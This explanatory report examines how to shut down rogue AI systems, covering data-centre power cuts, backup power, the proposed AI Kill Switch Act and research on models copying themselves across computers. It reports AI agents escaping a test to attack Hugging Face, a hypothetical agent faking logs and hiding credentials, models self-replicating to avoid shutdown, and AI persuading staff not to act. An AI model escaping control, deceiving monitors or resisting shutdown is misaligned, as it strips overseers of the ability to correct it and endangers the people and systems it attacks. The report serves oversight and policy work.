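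Even if staff had been paged earlier, they might have repeated a previous mistake. On 27 June, the staff on duty investigated an alert and correctly identified its source, but misjudged how serious it was. The new procedure would help only if the monitor put such an alert in the most serious category and the staff did not dismiss it as normal behaviour for a hacking test. OpenAI has promised clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve its restart, and Lee's post-mortem recommends that, before any emergency, named people be given the authority to shut agents down.

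OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models", which is close to LeCun's AI police. But any advantage from better defences may be short-lived. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that concentrating only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months. If they have the same motives, she said, they will try their hardest to find holes in the security. Cotra wants developers to remove the agents' motive to cheat, and she wants common rules for all developers.

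### What the outside investigators could not examine

Almost everything known about the shutdown comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, but OpenAI limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. They therefore did not examine the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the alert of 19 July or the shutdown. Even within the permitted period, nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. By agreement, they also left out how effective the safeguards were, how far the agents had penetrated, and whether OpenAI's investigation and repairs were adequate.

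OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' account, and it did remove some details about how it trained and used the research model. The researchers reported that, except where they noted otherwise, the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of GPT-5.6 Sol worth about $400,000. They also praised OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts. The work was a serious study of how the agents behaved, but it could not be an independent check on how OpenAI responded.

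Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, thinks outsiders should get more access. She pointed out that inspectors can examine nuclear and aircraft systems, although the makers of those systems also have trade secrets to protect. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI also did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents.

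It is also unclear how unusual the incident was. On 28 July, OpenAI said that it had found no other activity of comparable severity or scale. In September, however, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki. Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, said that after the Hugging Face attack he and a colleague had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

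## Shutting off an AI at a known data centre

A physical switch is most likely to work when people know exactly where an AI is running. The location of OpenAI's agents was known in July 2026, and most of the delay came before anybody tried to stop them. The engineering is fairly easy at a known site, but it is harder to find somebody who has both the right to act and a reason to do so in time.

### Emergency shutdown in industry

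Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with the automatic emergency shutdown systems in refineries and chemical plants. In such a plant, a controller might keep the pressure in a tank steady by adjusting a valve. If the controller fails, the pressure may rise until the tank bursts. The plant therefore has a safety system with its own pressure sensor, electronics and valve. This system stays inactive until the pressure passes a set limit, then shuts off the flow, whatever the controller is doing.

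The safety system has its own equipment because a fault in shared equipment could disable both it and the controller. Suppose the controller fails dangerously once in ten years, and the safety system misses one in 100 of those failures. If the two fail independently, the tank bursts about once in 1,000 years. But suppose they share a sensor, and sensor faults cause half of the controller's failures. The safety system misses all of those, so the tank bursts about once in 20 years.

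An AI's kill switch also needs to be independent of the AI. It is less independent if the shutdown command passes through servers the AI can administer, or if staff decide whether to use the switch by reading logs the AI can edit.

But AI is a harder case than a tank. Engineers know what pressure a tank can stand, so they can let the safety system act without human approval. Nobody has an equivalent measure for AI, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Nitzberg told Hall that a factory has "one big switch", but that for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

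### What a hand-worked switch solves

An AI can't use a computer to tamper with a physically separate switch. Even if it has taken over every server in a building, including the ones staff would use to stop it, it can't hold a circuit breaker closed.

The switch doesn't help people notice the danger, and the screens they rely on may still be on the AI's network. A company could reduce this weakness by keeping some instruments off that network too. A meter on the power cable can show roughly how hard the chips are working, and one on the network cable can show how much data is leaving the building, without relying on the servers' logs. The meters wouldn't show what the AI was doing, but heavy traffic overnight from a supposedly idle machine would be a good reason to investigate.

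The AI might also talk people out of using the switch, and how easy that is depends on who may use it. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of persuading any one person not to act, and two people are on duty. If either may use the switch alone, the AI has to persuade both, and it succeeds 9% of the time. If both have to agree, persuading one is enough, and it succeeds 51% of the time. Letting either person act alone is therefore much safer against persuasion, though it will also lead to more mistaken shutdowns.

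A company has to settle such rules before an emergency. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the campaign group ControlAI likewise describes its proposed switch as mainly a set of procedures. Goryachev, who writes about companies' use of AI, suggests testing a company by asking who may turn off an agent that misbehaves at 11pm on a Saturday, how long that takes, and whether anyone has tried it.

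### Six steps, with electricity last

Colgan and colleagues put cutting the electricity last in a series of six responses to an out-of-control AI, because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the AI | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the AI from the network and cancel its passwords and keys | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that no human knows about |
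| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on equipment the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force companies to cut the data centre's network connections | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the operator | Many private companies have to act, and one missed connection is a problem |
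| 6. Cut the data centre off from the electricity grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

A manual switch inside the building belongs to the fourth step. It is better placed than any switch the electricity company controls, because the data centre's staff can also shut off its batteries and generators.

Colgan and colleagues argue that the earlier steps are more likely to all fail together than it might seem, because the failures are not independent if the AI is working against its operators. The developer might be unwilling or unable to act, the AI might have turned the monitoring system against its owners, or people might be unable to agree quickly that they have lost control. A capable AI could try to cause all of these at once.

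The paper describes an imaginary AI that is only moderately dangerous to show where a power cut might be useful. A developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data centre, a building where different companies rent space for their computers. The licence gives the developer no control over the resulting agent or its hardware, so the developer can't shut it down.

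Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what to cancel. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. Throughout, it gives the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

This case is worth studying because law and organisation matter most in incidents of moderate severity. Officials might quickly override legal obstacles in a worldwide emergency, and the firm would probably turn off its own AI in a minor incident.

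The data centre's operator is now in the best position to act. It knows which machines the firm is renting and can cut their power without the developer's help. But the firm is paying its bills and insists that nothing is wrong, so the operator has to decide whether to believe outsiders and risk a lawsuit. If it refuses to act, a court order could compel it, but getting one takes time.

Cutting the network from outside would be less reliable. If the building has five connections and the authorities have an independent 90% chance of cutting each one in time, they have only a 59% chance of cutting all five. The building's staff could pull out every cable they can find, which is another reason to prefer a switch inside.

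### Cutting less than a whole building

Cutting power to a colocation data centre would also shut down all the other customers' computers. Some of these might belong to hospitals that the authorities were trying to protect.

Feldgoise and colleagues distinguish narrow interventions from broad ones at every level. On the network, someone could temporarily block one address or disconnect many, and in the data centre they could disconnect one chip or the whole site. If a malicious person is misusing a commercial model, blocking that person's address or access to the model may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, which the owners of the equipment would have to coordinate.

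A narrow cut requires better information. Suppose the operator in the imaginary case is 90% sure that the agent runs only on ten of the building's 200 racks. Cutting power to those ten spares the other 190, but leaves a 10% chance that the agent is still running. Cutting power to the whole building would remove that doubt, but severely disrupt everyone else who relies on it. The operator could compromise by switching off the ten racks and disconnecting the rest from the network until staff had checked them.

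### Backup power

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways in which a shutdown order could fail. Backup power is one of the most serious, and they cite two recent events in which data centres kept running after losing their grid connection.

Northern Virginia, which has a high concentration of data centres, has had several events of this kind. On 10 July 2024, a power line fault there caused six brief voltage drops in 82 seconds. About 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centres, disappeared from the grid, according to the *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North America's power grids. The data centres' own protective systems, not the utility's equipment, had disconnected them.

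Data centres do this because their computers and cooling equipment are sensitive to voltage disturbances. When the voltage drops, batteries instantly take over until the grid recovers or a generator starts. Some sites instead use a spinning flywheel, which supplies power while a diesel engine starts. Some data centres also count the disturbances and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until somebody reconnects them to the grid by hand. That was the main reason about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours.

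A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. A mechanical failure took another Virginia power line out of service at 7:56 a.m., and data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched to backup power without warning. Total demand on the grid run by PJM, which covers much of the mid-Atlantic region, fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. PJM called this the largest event of its kind in its history.

Backup power can also last a long time. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* cites Virginia's environmental regulator, which said that data centres in the state used backup power for several days after a substation fire in 2025. A government could try to stop further fuel deliveries, but by then an AI would have had days to act.

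A switch meant to stop an AI therefore has to cut the power between the backup supply and the chips. Some data centres also have small batteries in each rack, according to NERC, so the chips would keep running for a short time after someone cut the cables leading to the racks. Operators ought to test the switch so that they discover such details before an emergency.

Some future data centres won't have a grid connection to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes Amazon's plans for an off-grid, gas-powered site of 7.6 gigawatts in West Texas. Microsoft and Chevron are planning a similar site of about 2 gigawatts nearby. To shut down either site, outsiders would have to cut off its gas or enter it.

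The Virginia events are more encouraging about the risk that suddenly disconnecting a huge data centre would damage the grid. When a lot of demand disappears, frequency and voltage rise because power stations are briefly producing too much. PJM had no warning in July 2026 but still brought supply and demand back into balance within nine minutes, so it could probably cope with the planned disconnection of one site.

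On 16 July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to produce the first enforceable reliability standards for data centres and similar users by the end of the year. The standards are meant to keep the grid stable, and PJM complains that data centres disconnect from it too easily. Still, these discussions bring together the people who would know how to shut a data centre down completely.

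### Who could order the power cut?

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI's electricity at short notice. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for events inside a computing facility that could affect people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the AI could use the delay to copy itself elsewhere. At the average pace of the attack on Hugging Face, agents could take about 3,900 actions in a day.

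The government has emergency powers over electricity, but it normally uses them to keep the power on. The Energy Department's 202(c) orders generally let power stations run as much as they can during heat waves and cold snaps (Spotlight PA, 2026). During a winter storm in January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright authorised PJM and two other electricity companies to tell data centres to turn on their backup generators (Fortune, 2026). This would take the data centres off the grid but keep their computers running, which is almost the opposite of a kill switch. Still, it suggests that officials and grid operators have a way to reach data centres quickly.

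The owner of a data centre can turn off its own equipment without asking a judge, so the legal finding matters only when the owner refuses. Colgan and colleagues call the grid "at best a weak backstop" for that situation. Their findings are a good argument for giving someone clear authority over the switch inside the building, since no change in electricity law would stop the batteries from supplying power after the grid is cut off.

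A shutdown order also has to name the building that houses the chips an agent depends on. That building may be far from where the agent does harm, as it was in the attack on Hugging Face.

The importance of the paper's caveat about agents that can move rapidly to almost any device depends on which part of the agent moves. The program that directs an agent may be small enough for an ordinary laptop, but a large model needs much more powerful hardware. Cutting off the known site stops the agent if only the program has moved and it still sends its queries to a model there, but not if the model's weights have also moved.

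### Chips that need permission to run

Under the 2024 proposal for licensed chips, which the technology site Slashdot summarised, a regulator would periodically renew each chip's licence, and the producer would administer the system. A chip without a valid licence would stop working or run more slowly.

The time between renewals determines how long a shutdown can take. With a yearly licence, a rogue AI could keep running for months. Nitzberg's idea of sending a message every minute would cut the longest wait to a minute, but every chip would then depend on a constant supply of messages. If each message had a one-in-a-million chance of not arriving, a chip in a cluster of 100,000 would stop needlessly about every ten minutes. Engineers could let a chip miss a few messages before it stopped, but this would make shutdown slower. They would also have to plan for a failure at the office that sends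 the messages, which could stop every chip at once.

Someone could keep a rogue AI running by forging renewals, or shut down hospitals by blocking them. According to the proposal, a badly built mechanism could become a target for criminals.

A related proposal would require several parties to approve risky AI training, just as locks on nuclear weapons stop one person from launching them alone. Joint approval suits the decision to start training. Requiring it for an emergency shutdown would make mistaken shutdowns rarer, but it would also delay necessary ones and give the AI more people to persuade or deceive.

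### What destroying the hardware adds

After a power cut, a deceived employee or an owner who needs the revenue could switch the AI back on. Destroying the chips would prevent a restart at that site, and destroying the disks would also remove the weights stored there.

If the authorities control the building, they can get nearly all of this benefit without destroying anything. They can remove the disks, lock them up, and leave the chips disconnected. This also preserves the evidence investigators need to find out what the AI did and whether it sent copies elsewhere, which they might never learn after a fire or an explosion.

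Destroying the data centre makes more sense when the authorities can't get in or can't hold the site afterwards, for example because its owner is resisting them. This would be closer to a military attack than to a kill switch. It would take longer to arrange than pulling out a cable, and it could kill people in the building.

Shutting off one data centre also doesn't stop copies at other sites. Axios points out that the strongest systems have "no single plug to pull". A service designed to keep running after the accidental loss of a data centre may also keep running if someone destroys one deliberately.

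### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require the largest AI companies to be able to turn off their systems. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, according to congressional records, and it was still in committee when Hall wrote about it in mid-September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

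The draft law that Lieu published, dated 13 July, would apply to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. It would cover a company that operated such a system, offered it to others, and had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would exempt purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

These limits spare small companies, but they leave out some dangerous cases. A start-up with a very capable new model might have no revenue yet, and another company might keep its AI for its own use. Computing tends to get cheaper, so a model could drop below the $100 million limit without becoming any safer. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, which could fix some of these problems.

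Covered companies would need the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down. The Secretary could order them to do any of these things after a "covered incident", which means one of the following:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The AI does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
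- The AI conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The AI pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The list includes both a disaster with ten deaths and an act of concealment that might harm nobody. The bill leaves it to the Secretary to make the response proportionate, and the milder measures it suggests include slowing the AI down and disabling one of its capabilities. This gives the Secretary a lot of discretion, but it allows action before anyone dies.

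A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The request would not suspend the order, so the company would have to turn the AI off while it waited. It could also go to a federal appeals court. The company would also have to preserve the AI's weights and activity records, confirm that it had complied with the order, and let the government check.

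Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million, the larger fine would use up a year's revenue from the AI in 25 days. With 100 times that revenue, it would take nearly seven years. The Secretary could impose a fine only after notice and the chance of a hearing, so it would work as a deterrent but couldn't stop an AI within hours. The government would have to go to court to force a company that still refused.

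Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who decides to stop an AI and neglecting how to stop it. That seems only partly fair to this bill, which requires companies to have a working means of shutdown and the government to verify that they have used it. But the bill does not require a physically separate switch or cover backup power, so a company could comply entirely with software.

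### Would the attack on Hugging Face have counted?

The draft excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to find a system's flaws. The exclusion makes sense because developers have to provoke bad behaviour to study it, and they might look less carefully if every discovery could lead to a government order.

The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill's exclusion for testing applied. The better argument is that it didn't, because the attack had gone beyond the test. Hugging Face's servers weren't part of the test, and the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which was no longer the case. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so it isn't certain whether the exclusion applied.

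This gap may exist because the draft is dated three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. Rep. Ted Lieu's office has since published an article citing the incident as a reason to pass the bill, so Lieu presumably wants such cases to count. A sentence ending the exclusion as soon as an AI affects anything outside the test would close the gap. Congress would probably have to add that sentence, because the Secretary's power to update definitions covers companies and technologies but not incidents.

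It is also unclear whether the bill covers a model that a company hasn't released. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI hadn't released. OpenAI would almost certainly be a covered company because of its public products, and the Secretary might then be able to order it to stop any of its large models. On a narrower reading, the bill covers only the AI that a company sells. That would leave out the newest internal models, which may be the most dangerous.

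Even if the incident had counted, the government might have learned of it too late. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Counting from the 19 July alert, OpenAI's deadline would have been 3 August, five days after it shut down the last leftover checkpoint.

### Copies that somebody else runs

An order under the bill goes to a company and can achieve only what that company can do. In Colgan and colleagues' imaginary case, the Secretary could order the developer to stop the agent, but the licence gives the developer no control over it. The mid-sized firm does have control, but it probably earns much less than $500 million from the agent, so the bill wouldn't cover the firm.

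Regulators could close part of this gap. The bill requires the Secretary to make rules under which a company must be able to stop inference of its covered technology. If those rules applied to licensed copies, developers would need to keep a remote means of shutdown or write one into their contracts. Goryachev describes the same division of control for customers, who can disconnect an agent from their own systems but can't turn off the model behind it if another company runs it.

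A shutdown rule is harder to write for open-weight models. A rule that required shutting down every copy would in effect ban releasing the weights, and a looser rule would leave downloaded copies running. The bill requires the Secretary to consider how companies make weights available when updating the definitions, but it doesn't specify which kind of rule should apply.

If someone steals an AI's weights, or the AI copies itself to a stranger's computer, there might be no company that the government could order under the bill to shut down the copy. The developer could comply fully with the law by turning off everything it owned, and the copy would keep running. The bill is therefore suited to known sites with large, cooperative owners, and the government would need other powers to deal with an AI that has spread.

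### California, Britain and the European Union

California has acted faster than Congress, but its measure is less definite. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. H.R. 9917 would go further by requiring companies to have one. Feldgoise and colleagues mention the order alongside several federal bills.

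*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported that the UK government had rejected calls for a kill switch a few days earlier. The rest of that headline, "created in the US", points to an obvious argument against a purely British switch, which is that it couldn't stop an AI running in America. It could still stop one running in Britain, where a foreign developer might well rent computers. A country can therefore benefit from being able to turn off its own data centres even if it can't turn off all the others.

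In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Goryachev notes that this power has applied since 2 August 2026. Like the American bill, the article puts the responsibility on the model's provider, so it has the same weakness when someone else holds a copy of the model.

### Could someone attack the switch?

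A way to shut down an important AI could be useful to criminals or a hostile government. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the American bill, arguing that such switches would be dangerous, and the 2024 chip proposal acknowledges that its own switch could attract attackers.

The objection is strongest against switches that work remotely and affect many machines. If one organisation could stop every advanced chip in a country, breaking into it would be extremely valuable to an attacker. More security would reduce the danger but not remove it, and the attackers might include a rogue AI skilled at hacking.

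The objection that an attacker could trigger a kill switch is much weaker when the switch is worked by hand in one building, because the attacker would have to go there or deceive someone inside, and would stop only that site. The Washington Examiner article opens by imagining a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A circuit breaker has an advantage in that situation because it has no password to change.

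The American bill falls between these cases. An official sends an order and the company carries it out, so the government has no single button that controls every company's AI. An attacker with a forged order would also have to fool the company. Staff can reduce that risk by confirming the order through a separate channel, although each check adds to the delay. The company's own shutdown software would still be a target, but a company needs some way to turn off its products anyway.

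The harm from a false alarm depends on who is relying on the AI at the time. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that AI is rapidly becoming essential to American critical infrastructure and is being adopted faster than its risks can be protected against. As reliance on AI grows, an attacker will gain more by triggering a shutdown, and officials will have more reason to hesitate over a justified one.

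The bill partly addresses this. The Secretary would consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and the bill suggests moving dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. An earlier version would probably work with the same equipment, but it might also have the fault that made the shutdown necessary, so a hospital would be safer with a backup from another developer.

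## AI models that copy themselves to other computers

A shutdown order doesn't stop copies of an AI on machines that nobody has identified. Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether AI models could create such copies. Some models can now break into a badly protected computer and set up a working copy of themselves there, but no test has shown that the copies could survive for long outside a laboratory.

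### What a model has to copy

A language model normally can't read its own weights, so it can't reproduce itself by writing them out. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent with access to a computer's files can instead copy the file that holds the weights and start a new instance. The copy has the same abilities and faults as the original, so copying alone doesn't make an AI more capable.

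A new copy also needs software to run the model and a program that lets the model use tools. A copy that relied on a company's servers would stop when the company turned them off, so Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested only open-weight models in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*.

### Copying on a prepared computer

Pan's team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave agents the instruction "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and left them alone. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Agents using Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten trials, and agents using Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine of ten. No agent refused. In one failed trial, the agent shut down the program running its own model, which switched the agent off.

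This was an easy version of the task because the files were already on the computer, the hardware was powerful enough, and nobody was trying to stop the agent.

In one variation, the researchers added code that detected attempts to shut the agent down and prompted it to copy itself first. The agent did so, and the copy contained the same code. Because the researchers added this code, the result is not evidence that the model would try to avoid shutdown on its own. Still, a kill switch that gives an AI time to react is clearly worse than one that works without warning, such as a power cut.

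A follow-up by Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves. The smallest of these had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with size, from 10% of trials at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. In some trials, an agent working on an unrelated task discovered that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to.

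Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the separate skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Its RepliBench tests include passing identity checks at a financial service and buying computing time from a cloud company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

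AISI still thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models were best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. A real attempt also needs every stage to work. If each of four stages had an independent 60% chance of success, all four would succeed only 13% of the time.

### Breaking into the next computer

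Early tests gave the agent access to the computer it was copying itself to. Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, did not provide that access in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Each agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a model there and get the model to answer queries. The success rates in the table exclude runs in which the agent refused the task.

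| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Success rate | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Its own | 19% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | Its own | 13% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Its own | 33% | 19% |

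Scores rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. But Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, which stay on their makers' servers, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. Their scores measure how well they can set up a model on someone else's computer, and don't show that Claude could copy itself off Anthropic's servers.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy. When a copy of the largest Qwen model attacked a second server, it succeeded in 9% of runs, and copies at the next stage succeeded in 6%. If the stages are independent, all three would succeed in a row without help about once in 1,000 attempts. But an agent can keep trying. At 6% per attempt, it would need about 17 attempts on average, which might take less than a day if it always had a new target.

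In a separate demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter model started on a computer in Canada and copied itself to the United States, Finland and India in turn. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy could still have continued.

These servers were much easier targets than most companies' computers. Each had one simple flaw, no security software and chips suitable for running the model, and the agent didn't have to find its target. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips would probably be the main obstacle in the real world, but they didn't test this. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, who considered the experiment closer to automated hacking.

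*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises another team's tests of an AI worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself and uses a language model to plan each attack. In 15 seven-day experiments, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines on a closed network, and in some cases the copies reached a seventh generation. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training ended, so it wasn't limited to attacks it had learned in training. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the worm made no effort to hide. Repairing software, cancelling passwords and isolating infected machines would still stop it from spreading.

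According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the agent in this kind of attack found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time and then copied itself 88% of the time, for an overall success rate of around 37%. However, it had ready-made tools for the copying stage. Without such tools, Palisade's Qwen agents often got into a server and then failed to install the model.

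### Televisions instead of data centres

In the newest tests, researchers examined whether an AI could spread without powerful chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with small models and cheap household devices. A model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they tried.

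Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, each with 4 GB of memory and costing about $55. The model ran slowly on this hardware, which cost about $825 in total.

In a separate experiment, the researchers placed an AI worm on a simulated network of eight such devices. GLM-5.2, the large open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but couldn't complete the whole sequence. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, the smaller models' success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later generations.

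Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, as saying that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers had used their own software to start the models and instructed them to spread, and the target machines required no password.

Kurtzer is right that the test doesn't show that a small model could spread across real homes. But the hardware works, which removes one of the better reasons for thinking that an escaped AI would have to hide in a data centre. A model split across 15 boxes would be fragile, though. If each box is on and connected 95% of the time, and there are no spares, all 15 are available at once only 46% of the time.

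### What a copy needs to keep running

Air and colleagues credit METR with introducing the idea of "rogue replication" in 2024. The term refers to AI agents acquiring resources and evading shutdown, which is much harder than copying a file. A copy needs its weights, suitable chips, electricity and a network connection for as long as it runs, and it has to pay for them or steal them.

The smaller Qwen models in Palisade's tests ran on a single chip that costs $1–2 an hour to rent. A copy that paid its own rent would have to earn roughly $9,000–18,000 a year. It would also need an account with a cloud company, which would have a record of the payments and could turn the machine off. A stolen computer costs the AI nothing, but its owner may notice that it has become slow or is using more electricity, and may restart or replace it.

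A copy also faces a trade-off between surviving and causing harm. If it spends all its effort earning money and finding new machines, it does little else, but attacking hospitals would give people a strong reason to look for it. The most harmful copies will therefore often be the easiest to notice, though operators can't rely on this because a copy could stay quiet for months.

### Does size make a frontier model easy to find?

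The most capable models are very large files and need a lot of hardware to run. Nolan reports that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters, and that models of this size have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and shut them down.

The figures in the table are based on one byte per parameter, which is about right for the largest Qwen model in Palisade's tests. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection carries 125 million bytes a second. The last column is the minimum number of 80 GB chips needed to hold the weights.

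| Parameters | File size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Gbit/s | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 27 GB | 3.6 minutes | 22 seconds | 1 |
| 122 billion | 122 GB | 16 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 13 |
| 5 trillion | 5 TB | 11 hours | 1.1 hours | 63 |

Sending a trillion-parameter model at 10 gigabits per second takes less than 15 minutes, while OpenAI now gives its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If a supervising AI only alerts people, they could therefore respond too late, so it would be better to block large outgoing transfers automatically. Limiting the total data that leaves the building would also help. If a server could send out only 10 GB a day, a 1 TB file would take 100 days, though a 27 GB file would take less than three.

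A model's size is a bigger handicap after it escapes. A trillion-parameter model needs at least 13 powerful chips with fast connections between them. Renting 13 would cost around $285,000–455,000 a year at the rates Air and colleagues give for the better of their two chips. The chips alone could draw about 9 kilowatts, which would stand out in a house but not in a data centre. Few places have such equipment, and most of their owners keep records. If an AI of this size escaped, investigators could at least narrow their search to these places.

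Air and colleagues suggest that an escaped AI doesn't have to be that large, because a frontier model could train a smaller one to imitate it, or use a different model altogether, as Claude and GPT did in their tests. This would make the AI cheaper to run and harder to find. But the smaller model would probably be less capable than the original, and a different model might not share the original's aims.

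Defenders would then have stronger models and far more compute than the copies they were hunting, as LeCun and Vermeer expect. This advantage may be temporary. AISI estimated in 2025 that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so small escaped copies could later replace themselves with better open models.

### Weights that anyone can download

The maker of an open-weight model already can't shut it down with a kill switch, because anyone who has downloaded the model can run it without contacting the maker. Safety training doesn't offer much protection either, because users can remove it with further training, as Air and colleagues note.

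The maker could ask Hugging Face and similar sites to take down the model's weights, which would help a little. In some of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first computer, and a takedown would have prevented that. But everyone who already had the weights would keep them and could upload them again.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that attackers could download GLM-5.2 and run it on their own machines. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February and could turn off. Within about four months, then, similar hacking ability was available in a model that nobody could turn off. This seriously limits what a kill switch at a leading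 company can achieve. The company can stop its own model, but someone else may be running a similar one without a switch a few months later.

Jie Tang, the founder of the company that makes GLM-5.2, has said the company will probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year. Axios also reported that much of the AI-written attack code researchers had found in real use was not very good, so access to a capable model doesn't automatically make someone a capable attacker.

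A downloaded model isn't a rogue AI just because its maker can't recall it, and most people who run one can turn off their own computers. A model becomes harder to shut down when someone tells it to spread to other computers, or when an agent running on it does so without permission, because the owners of those computers may not know they have anything to turn off.

### Removing a thousand copies

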